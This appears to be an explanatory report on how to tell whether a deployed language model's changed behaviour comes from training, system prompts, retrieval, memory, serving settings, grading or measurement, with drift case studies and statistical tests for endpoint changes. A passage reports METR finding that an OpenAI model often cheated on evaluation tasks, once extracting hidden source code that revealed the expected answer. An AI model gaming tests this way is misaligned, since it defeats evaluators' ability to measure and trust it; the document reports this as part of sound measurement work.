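# How to tell whether a deployed language model has learned or something around it has changed

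## What can change in a deployed language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Code around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. These probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that the developer sets by training before release. A model is deployed once people can use it through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests.

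People often call everything behind the chat window "the model", which causes confusion when the answers change. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three problems in the product around the model: a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from the conversation, and a new instruction to keep answers short. The company found that its API was unaffected. Someone who notices a change like this may not be able to tell from the outside whether the model has learned something or something around it has changed.

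### From the question to the answer

Suppose a user selects Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's chat app and asks which model is the newest in the company's Claude Fable line. The harness, the product code that assembles the model's input, first adds a system prompt before the question. This prompt contains instructions from the provider or developer that the user often doesn't see. The one in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) runs to thousands of words on tone, refusals, the company's products and other topics. The harness may also add stored memory, which consists of notes or past conversations kept outside the weights. It may also run retrieval, which fetches web pages or documents and adds their text. All this text is the context, and the user's question can be a tiny share of it.

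A router then decides which model and which machine will handle the request. The user usually gets the model they chose, but when someone selects Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 answers queries on some sensitive topics instead. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. The serving software may also use a prompt cache, which reuses saved computation for text the model has already processed, or a response cache, which returns an old answer without running the model.

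If the model does run, its weights turn the context into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Sampling code converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual rule, in which zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If the only two possible tokens have scores 2 and 1, the code draws the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. The weights are the same in all three cases, so changing only the temperature could make a model look more decisive or more erratic.

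The whole path fits into one expression:

answer ~ p(answer | context; weights, serving settings)

The context, the weights and the serving settings determine a probability distribution, and the answer is a random draw from it. Serving settings here include the temperature, the amount of reasoning, the numerical format and the hardware. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different replies even when nothing has changed. If the distribution has changed, then at least one of the context, the weights and the serving settings has changed too, and different people control them.

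| Part | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| User's text and preferences | The user |
| System prompt | The provider in its own apps; the developer in products built on the API |
| Stored memory | The user, and the harness when it saves notes automatically |
| Retrieved documents | The owner of the database, or anyone who edits a page on the web |
| Harness | The provider or developer |
| Router, caches, hardware | The provider |
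| Temperature, reasoning effort | The provider, and often the developer or user |
| Weights | The provider, or whoever hosts the model |

Everything in the table can change without any training, including the weights in the last row. A provider can compress the weights by storing them at lower precision (quantization), or serve a different model under the same name. "Parameter update" is a convenient term for any change to the weights, whatever caused it.

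Outsiders see little of this. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the company's app prompts do not apply to its API, so the same model can start behaving differently in the apps but not through the API. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer apps but not those for Claude Code, an omission Willison (2026) regrets in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Other providers can disclose less. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 API endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models) for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, but their method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

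### Training, ordinary use and examples in the context

Training consists of a great many small corrections. The software gives the model a piece of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers it:

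θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to every weight, and η for the size of the step. Ordinary use involves only the first part of this procedure, in which the model takes in text and outputs probabilities. Nobody supplies a correct next token, so there is no loss and no step, and the weights stay exactly the same however many conversations the model has. The provider may collect those conversations and train a later version on them, but that is a separate process. Models are rarely updated between tasks, which *Memento-Skills*, a 2026 paper on agents that build their own library of skills, attributes to the cost and complexity of updating parameters continually.

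A model with fixed weights can still pick up new behaviour from its context. For instance, a shop that sorts complaints by its own codes might put three examples in the prompt: a wet parcel is K7, a wrong colour is K2, and a parcel that never arrived is K9. The model can then label a fourth complaint correctly, but without those examples it can't tell what K7 means.

Researchers call this in-context learning. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes training as an outer loop that produces the weights, and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs while the model answers and leaves the weights unchanged. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it under "Learning, not Training" and compares its weakness to long-term memory loss.

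How much a model learns from its context is debatable. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, modelled the training data as a mixture of many tasks and concluded that the examples in a context mostly identify which task the user wants, rather than teach it. On that reading, the model could already sort complaints, and the shop's three lines identified which sorting to apply. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a context can be mathematically equivalent to a temporary change in some of the weights, though the stored weights do not change. When explaining a change in behaviour, it is more useful to know that an effect of the context should disappear once the text that caused it is gone.

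### Two meanings of "learning"

A harness can save text and put it back into the model's input later. An agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop so that it can use tools and work through a task. If an agent writes down a lesson on Monday and reads it again on Tuesday, whether it has learned depends on what we mean by "learned".

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on sequences of professional assignments, counts this as learning. It describes the learner by its weights θ and its harness state, written h here, which holds notes, saved skills and the like. Experience e updates the pair:

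(θ_new, h_new) = U(θ_old, h_old, e)

When the weights θ are frozen, U replaces h and leaves θ unchanged. The definition still applies if the update aims to improve performance on later tasks and preserves useful earlier abilities. All 17 systems in the test ran with frozen weights. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the 600 levels even with feedback and a second attempt. That score combines what the weights could already do with whatever the notes added, so I would not treat it as a measure of how much any agent learned, in either sense of the word.

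In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) object to the wide usage. They separate techniques that change θ (or some other durable trained component) from techniques that change the context, and compare an agent's notes to a diary. A person must open the diary at the right page to use a lesson written there, but can use a lesson they have absorbed anywhere. An agent that only keeps notes starts every session with the same weights, so what it can do without the notes doesn't change.

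They back this up with a theorem. Suppose a job involves k basic concepts, each question combines two of them, and a frozen model with stored examples in its context gets at most a fraction ᾱ of unseen combinations right. To reach an accuracy of 1 − δ over all combinations, the store must hold at least

(1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ) × k(k − 1) / 2

examples. With 100 concepts, a ceiling of 60% and a target of 90%, that comes to roughly 3,700 of the 4,950 possible pairs. A suitable trained model could need far fewer, because it can pick up the rule for combining concepts. Everything hangs on the ceiling, though. If the model can work out the rule from the examples in front of it, ᾱ reaches the target and the gap disappears. Xu and colleagues accept this, and also say that they have no experiment on a frontier model with matched computing budgets.

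Some good evidence supports the wide usage. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) compared places to store the experience of an agent that acts in a physical or simulated space. The agent with by far the best results used retrieval, and under the narrow usage it had learned nothing. Adding retrieval to identical weights raised the success rate by 34 percentage points, nearly tripling it. That comparison was exploratory; the preregistered comparison, in which the weights also differed, showed a gain of 23 points. Versions with the experience trained into their weights stayed near the baseline.

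However, lasting notes don't guarantee improvement. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. When the model repeatedly condensed its experience of them into notes, its accuracy fell, even though correct solutions were available at every step. The wide usage of "learned" therefore needs evidence both that the notes changed and that the agent got better.

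From here on, "learning" has the narrow meaning of a parameter update produced by training on data. The wide meaning covers both a rewritten note and a retrained model, which someone investigating a change has to tell apart. The narrow meaning also excludes compression, which alters the weights without teaching the model anything. The wide meaning is still reasonable, and probably more useful to someone deciding whether to buy an agent.

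### Four explanations for one answer

Return to the user who asks Opus 5 about the newest Fable model. The prompt that Anthropic dated 30 October 2026 lists Claude Fable 5.1. The prompt dated 9 November lists Claude Fable 5.2, and puts the end of Opus 5's reliable knowledge at May 2026. A user who asked on both dates could reasonably conclude that the assistant had just learned the news. At least four things could produce the new answer:

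- **System prompt.** Anthropic edited the list of models. The published prompts document this edit, and it is enough to explain the answer without anything else.
- **Retrieval.** The user had web search switched on, and the harness placed a page about the release in the context.
- **Stored memory.** The user had mentioned Fable 5.2 in another chat, and the harness brought that chat or a note about it back.
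- **Weights.** Anthropic trained the model further on newer text.

The model would give the same reply in each case, but only the last case is learning. I think that case is also the least likely for news a few days old, because the other routes are much quicker. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends external memory for facts that go out of date quickly, direct edits to the weights for small factual corrections, and further training for broad, stable material. A prompt can even state that it is the source of what the model knows. The one for Opus 5 also covers a suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, and states of those events that "Claude knows about them only from this notice".

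Identifying the cause matters because different causes need different fixes. If a line in the system prompt made the answers worse, the provider can remove it, as Anthropic did with its limit on answer length four days after introducing it. If the cause is a bad web page, the developer cannot restore the page but can exclude it from retrieval. If the cause is a parameter update, the developer can return to an earlier snapshot, a version that the provider has promised to keep fixed, if the provider still offers one.

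The amount of re-testing needed also depends on what changed. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically affects all the weights, and Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning in one domain changed answers in others. A developer who learns of a parameter update should therefore re-test even tasks that nobody meant to alter. A prompt edit affects only the products that use the prompt, but it can also change how they perform on tasks it wasn't meant to alter. Anthropic's instruction about length contributed to worse code, and one of the company's evaluations showed a 3% drop.

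Suppose an assistant repeats a home address that a user once typed. If the address came from stored memory, the user can delete it. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* describes a reset that permanently erases Claude's saved memories, and a separate setting for searching past chats, which the user would also need to check. If training has put the address into the weights, there is no entry to delete, and deleting the original chat would not change the trained model. Xu and colleagues note that removing the influence of a single example from the weights can be harder than deleting a stored entry.

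## Checking the questions, users, logs and grading first

It helps to check that the answers have changed at all before looking for a cause. The evidence is usually a score, a wave of complaints or a pattern in a log, and these depend not only on the model but also on which questions were in the test, which users sent the requests, who or what graded the answers, and what the logging software recorded. A change in any of these can produce drift (a measured change in behaviour over time) even when the system is the same as before.

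### Test questions

The best-known claim of drift dates from 2023, when many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4. In the test that drew the most attention, the model had to say whether a number was prime, with an instruction to think step by step. The first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all prime, and GPT-4 seemed to do far worse in June than in March.

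Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time*, pointed out that the correct answer to every question was yes. They gave the same snapshots 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. When every question has the same answer, a model that always guesses the same way scores close to 100% or 0%, depending on its guess. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were about equally bad at the task and that only the guess had changed.

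The revised paper adds 500 composites, drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. On this mixed set, accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, barely better than chance. The June version correctly identified only about 2.4% of the primes but 99.8% of the composites. The March version must have recognised at least 68% of the primes, because even a perfect score on the composites would have earned it only 50 of its 84 points. A tester who gave the June version only composites one week and only primes the next would have recorded a fall from nearly 100% to about 2%, even though the model hadn't changed.

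Adding composites answers the complaint that every correct answer was yes, but it doesn't show that the March version was better at arithmetic. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so a model can spot them without division. A rule that calls numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score just under 84% on the revised test, almost exactly GPT-4's March score. Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this shortcut by using only composites that are the product of two primes above 30.

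Chen and colleagues inspected eight of the March answers by hand. They judged the reasoning mostly sound and found seven of the eight conclusions correct. But in one printed answer, about the number 19,997, the model listed the possible divisors and wrote that none of them works, without doing any division. Eight answers are too few to settle the matter. A better test would mix primes with composites that have no small factors, with results reported separately for each group.

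More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from behaviour, since a model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. They argue that capabilities come from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows mostly affects behaviour. GPT-4's behaviour clearly did change. Its average answer to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step, as Narayanan and Kapoor also saw. The instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made practically no difference in June.

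Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions 50 easy programming problems and submitted the output directly to an automatic checker. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first paper hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. For the revised paper, the researchers stripped out the text that wasn't code, and 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers passed. Software that ran the output directly would have broken, even though the code inside the answers had improved.

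Any comparison also needs an estimate of how much the answers vary by chance. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-3.5 (an older OpenAI model) changed 27% of its answers between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the difference. Many individual answers can also change while average accuracy moves only a little. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers were different, because the newer version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

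The check is to run both versions at least twice on the same questions, worded identically, with each possible answer correct for some of them. It also helps to compare the answers one by one and to calculate the score a model would get if it always gave the same answer.

### Users

Companies often measure a model's success rate on live traffic, where users choose the questions. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, and these rates stay the same. If the product becomes popular with engineers and the share of hard requests rises from 30% to 50%, the overall success rate falls from 78% to 70%.

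| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard requests | 30% | 50% |
| Success on easy requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on hard requests | 50% | 50% |
| Overall success | 78% | 70% |
| Overall success, using the old mix | 78% | 78% |

Overall success is an average in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

overall success = Σ (share of group g) × (success rate in group g)

Before the change this comes to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%, and afterwards to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. The overall success rate drops eight points although the model does just as well on each kind of request. The company can discover this by stratifying (comparing easy requests with easy ones and hard with hard) or by reweighting (combining the new success rates with the old shares, as in the last row of the table).

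A change in the mix of requests can also hide a real decline. Suppose the share of hard requests later goes back to 30%, while success on easy requests stays at 90% and overall success stays at 70%. Someone who looked only at the overall figure would see no change, but success on hard requests must have fallen from 50% to about 23%.

Both repairs depend on how the company groups requests. If it labels a request "hard" because the model failed at it, a decline in the model will look like a shift toward harder requests. The label should come from the request itself. Reweighting also can't help with a new kind of request, because there is no old success rate for comparison.

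The mix of uses can shift within a few months. Anthropic (2026) compared Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and February 2026 in the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes this partly to students being on holiday and partly to new, more casual users.

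Experienced users seem to get better results. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap narrowed to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 points once it also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use, so model choice alone doesn't explain the difference. Practice may not explain it either, because early adopters may be more technical, and people who got poor results may have left before Anthropic took its sample. Claude itself also judged which conversations were successful.

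A 5-point gap in success rates between newer and more experienced users can explain only small changes in the overall rate. If the share of newer users rose by 20 percentage points, overall success would fall by one point. A 10-point fall would need another explanation, possibly a change in some other feature of the users.

The user's knowledge of the task is one such feature. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Sessions in which the user looked like a novice reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success requires hard evidence such as passing tests. The comparison controls for the month and for the kind, subject and estimated value of the work. If a product succeeded 15% of the time for novices and 30%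 for other users, an increase in the share of novices from 10% to 30% would lower its overall success rate from 28.5% to 25.5%.

However, I would be careful about stratifying by this rating. Claude rated each user's expertise after reading the whole session, and one of the signals was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. If a model starts making more mistakes, its users have more to correct, so the same people could start to look more expert. A user's sign-up date or the text of their first request doesn't have this problem.

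Complaints are harder to correct for in this way, because users' standards can change too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a popular explanation for the 2023 complaints, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it. A user who suspects a decline can resend old prompts and compare the new answers with the saved ones, ideally without knowing which is which.

### Grading

Many tests use a judge model, a language model that reads and grades each answer. Judge models change too. Suppose an assistant passes 80% of a fixed set of questions in January and 70% in June, but in between, the provider replaced the judge model with a stricter version. You can't tell from the scores alone whether the assistant got worse.

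The remedy is to keep the January answers and have the June judge grade them again. If it passes 70% of them, the change of judge accounts for the entire fall. If it passes 80%, the change of judge made no difference overall and the answers got worse. If it passes 75%, the judge and the answers each account for about half the fall. Running the January judge on the June answers also helps, if the provider still offers that judge, because the new one might be stricter only about a certain style, such as long answers. When the two judges disagree about how much has changed, people can grade a sample.

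This only works if the tester has kept the full answers as well as the grades. The tester also needs the full answers when the grader is a simple program. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. GPT-4's score on questions that needed several searches rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one of their examples, the March version had found the right answer but hadn't put it in the format LangChain required, so the software returned an error. A tester who had kept the full text could have counted that answer as correct.

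Regular reports can also change their methods between editions. For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations at a higher rate and introduced a new classifier for what each conversation produced. A difference between the March and June editions could therefore come from the users, the model or the measurement, unless someone recalculates both with the same method.

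The statistics that turn grades into a headline number are another part of the measurement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete. It has a suite of about 230 tasks, with a measured or estimated time that a person would need for each, and fits this curve to a model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person would need, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fitting software had mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made the curves too shallow and the horizons of strong models too long. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A reader who compared a ten-hour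 horizon from February with an eight-hour horizon from late March might have thought that the model had declined, although METR had only changed the calculation. METR compared the old and new estimates for every model, which is the right way to handle such a correction.

Other defensible choices make an even bigger difference. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, mostly because it did very well on a handful of public ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those public tasks. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes improved its record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on very easy tasks, which keep the curve shallow, the curve can drop more steeply around the long tasks. METR found that most reasonable choices still give results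 inside its confidence intervals, but those intervals often span a factor of two in each direction.

In June 2026, METR (2026) faced a harder problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

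| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest of the three figures is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three come from the same attempts by the same model. METR does not consider any of them robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

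A model's score can change between two tests because the rule for scoring cheating, or the detector used to find it, has changed. If the second detector catches more cheating, and each caught attempt counts as a failure, the score falls even if the model cheats as often as before. Testers should apply one rule and one detector to both sets of attempts. They should also report the rate of cheating separately, because a single score can hide a real change in how often the model cheats.

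### Logs

Logs contain only what the software records, though they may seem safer than scores because nobody has to grade them. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code had become unfit for complex engineering. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she based her complaint on more than 6,800 sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

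The GitHub user benvanik (2026) published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis with matching totals that Claude had written from the logs. According to the analysis, the text of the model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before it answers, started to disappear from the logs on 5 March and was completely gone by 12 March. The analysis also found that the median length of the thinking had already fallen by 67%, from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 in late February. Over roughly the same period, the number of files the model read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0.

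Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that the thinking had disappeared from the logs on users' computers only because Claude Code had stopped showing it, and that the model was still thinking as before. He accepted that two other changes could have affected how much it thought. One was "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason and became the default when Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February. The other was a lower default for reasoning effort in early March.

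The display change can explain why the logs contain no thinking after 12 March, and so why a program counting the visible text would find none. It can't explain the shorter thinking in late February, when the logs still contained all the text. Nor does it directly explain the drop in files read per edit, because the logs record those actions separately.

The timing is also evidence against the display change as the cause. benvanik's analysis estimates the length of hidden thinking from the length of an encrypted "signature" that stays in the logs. When the thinking text was visible, its length and the signature's were closely correlated (0.971). The estimated median was about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 after the text was hidden. If hiding the text had reduced the thinking, the estimate should have fallen further at that point.

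These estimates have weaknesses too, because a user can no longer check whether the signature still tracks the text once the text is gone. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* also explains that the visible text is only a summary of the model's reasoning. I would therefore trust the direction of the change more than the number of characters.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that much more than the display changed between the two periods. The baseline for thinking ends on 8 February, the day before Opus 4.6 launched, so the early and late sessions may well have used different models. Claude had also deleted the January logs, which left only ten days for the baseline. The user went from running 1–3 sessions at a time in February to 5–10 or more in early March, spread over ten projects. That is a large change in the mix of work, and the analysis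 doesn't compare the same kind of work before and after. However, the number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, before the user started running more sessions.

One of its most striking numbers comes from a script that caught Claude stopping too early or avoiding responsibility. The script went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user had added each phrase in the script after seeing Claude use it in the bad incidents of March, so it would naturally find many matches that month. Running the finished list of phrases over the February transcripts would give a fairer comparison.

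The analysis asks Anthropic to report the number of thinking tokens with each response, which would let users see how much the model had reasoned even when the reasoning text is hidden. Users can't tell this from the settings alone. In another exchange, bcherny looked at five transcripts from a user and confirmed that every request had asked for high effort. The turns in which the model made things up still contained no reasoning.

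The users could still have been right, and Anthropic later confirmed that the lower effort setting was one of the causes. But the logs couldn't have shown how much worse Claude Code had become. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the head of the security company TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure doesn't settle the question either, because we can't tell how much of the drop came from Claude without the tasks, the grading rules and the variation between repeated runs.

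Tests can also pass when there is a real problem. When Anthropic began to investigate in early March, it found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. One bug that it introduced later that month affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so repeating a test that used only fresh sessions would not have found it.

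## Testing whether an endpoint's outputs have changed

The most direct way to look for a change is to send an endpoint the same prompts at two different times and compare the answers. Some answers will probably differ even if nothing has changed, so the tester first needs to know how much variation to expect.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The most familiar reason the same prompt can get different answers is sampling, the random draw of each token. But answers often vary even at temperature zero, where the code always takes the highest-scoring token and should produce the same answer every time.

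Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test on a large Qwen3 model whose weights are public. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

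The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size, so other people's traffic can slightly shift a model's scores. If two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text.

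The researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against the common explanation that outputs vary because a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the researchers switched to code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The fix slowed the server in a separate speed test, where a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, a program for serving models. Someone who runs their own server can use it, but a customer of a commercial API can't control which code the provider runs.

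Hardware adds more variation. Providers often spread requests over many GPUs, and different types of GPU or versions of the software can round differently.

### Comparing the endpoint with itself

To measure this noise, the tester collects two sets of answers from the endpoint when they have no reason to suspect a change, and calculates the difference between the sets the same way as for January and June. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference noise alone can produce. The difference between January and June is evidence of a change only if it is larger than nearly all of the differences from these repetitions.

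*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) ran this check on five older OpenAI models by comparing two halves of each model's texts. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed, and testers usually report a change when it is below 5%. The five p-values ranged from 23% to 90%, so the test raised no false alarms. This is reassuring but not very strong evidence, because even a faulty test with a false-alarm rate of 20% would raise none in five comparisons about a third of the time.

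In a larger check, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran three open-weight models on two types of GPU and repeatedly compared the answers, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Their own test indicated a difference in 6–9% of trials, and an older test did so in 8–14%. Either the hardware altered the answers a little, or the tests raise more false alarms than they should. Either way, a tester who relied on the nominal 5% would get too many alarms.

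The baseline should include every variation the tester wants to ignore. If all the baseline requests go out at three in the morning, when the server is quiet, the effects of ordinary daytime traffic could later look like a change. Spreading both sets of requests over the same hours and several days reduces this risk.

### How many questions to ask

Suppose an assistant answers 70% of 500 questions correctly in January and 66% of another 500 in June. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two such scores varies by chance, is

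SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of questions each time. This comes to about 2.9 percentage points, so the fall of 4 points is only about 1.4 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a gap of at least that size in either direction would still turn up about 17% of the time. The usual 5% threshold corresponds to 1.96 standard errors.

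That doesn't mean the assistant is unchanged. If its true success rate really had fallen from 70% to 66%, a test of this size would detect the fall only about 27% of the time. This probability is called the test's power. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of questions needed each time is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

or about 2,100. Smaller changes are much more expensive to detect. A fall from 70% to 68% would take about 8,400 questions each time.

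Using the same questions both times helps a lot because it removes the luck of getting an easy or a hard set. If 40 of the 500 answers go from right to wrong between January and June, and 20 go from wrong to right, the score still falls by 4 points. But the standard error of the paired difference is only about 1.5 points, so the fall is 2.6 standard errors. If answers changed in these proportions, about 580 questions would give 80% power.

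The benefit of pairing depends on most answers staying the same. If 44% of the questions switched between right and wrong, pairing would be no better than using two separate sets of questions. When sampling makes the answers that unstable, the tester can ask each question several times and compare the averages.

### Testing every day

Repeating a test every day makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

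The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 30 tests then needs a p-value below about 0.17%. Dima and colleagues use the same correction when they test many features of a text at once. However, the stricter threshold makes real changes harder to detect, and the tester has to set the number of tests in advance.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses e-values, which suit monitoring with no fixed end date. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. The tester multiplies each new e-value into a running product. If nothing changes, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. The tester can therefore check every day and stop as soon as the product reaches 20.

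### Tracking log probabilities

Sending thousands of questions a day soon becomes expensive. Chauvin and colleagues avoid this cost by looking at the model's token probabilities rather than its answers. Suppose the probability of some token falls from 50% to 48%. A tester who can only count how often the token appears would need about 9,800 samples from before the drop and 9,800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the API reports log probabilities, the tester can see the value fall from −0.69 to −0.73, and only has to check that the drop is larger than the usual fluctuation.

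Their method, logprob tracking, has five steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" as the prompt, and ask for one token of output along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. APIs that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request N times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log probability in that list.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. Call the averages for token i āᵢ and b̄ᵢ.
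4. Calculate the mean absolute difference over all the tokens seen, where m is the number of tokens: S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|
5. Mix the replies from both periods, deal them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share in which S was at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.53, −1.12 and −3.07 in the second. The differences are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.07, so S is 0.06. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an S that large, the p-value is 0.3%, and the tester can conclude that something has changed.

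The last step is called a permutation test. Shuffling removes any systematic difference between the periods, so the test works like comparing the endpoint with itself. It assumes that the replies are interchangeable when nothing has changed. If all the requests from one afternoon reach the same type of GPU, those replies will resemble one another, and the test could falsely indicate a change in the model.

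Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the method can detect. It produces 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it slightly, adding random noise to its weights, or removing some of them. They applied it to five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and mixed in other users' prompts to imitate the noise of a busy server.

They compared logprob tracking with two alternatives. One scores the model on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compares the text of whole answers. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

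| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

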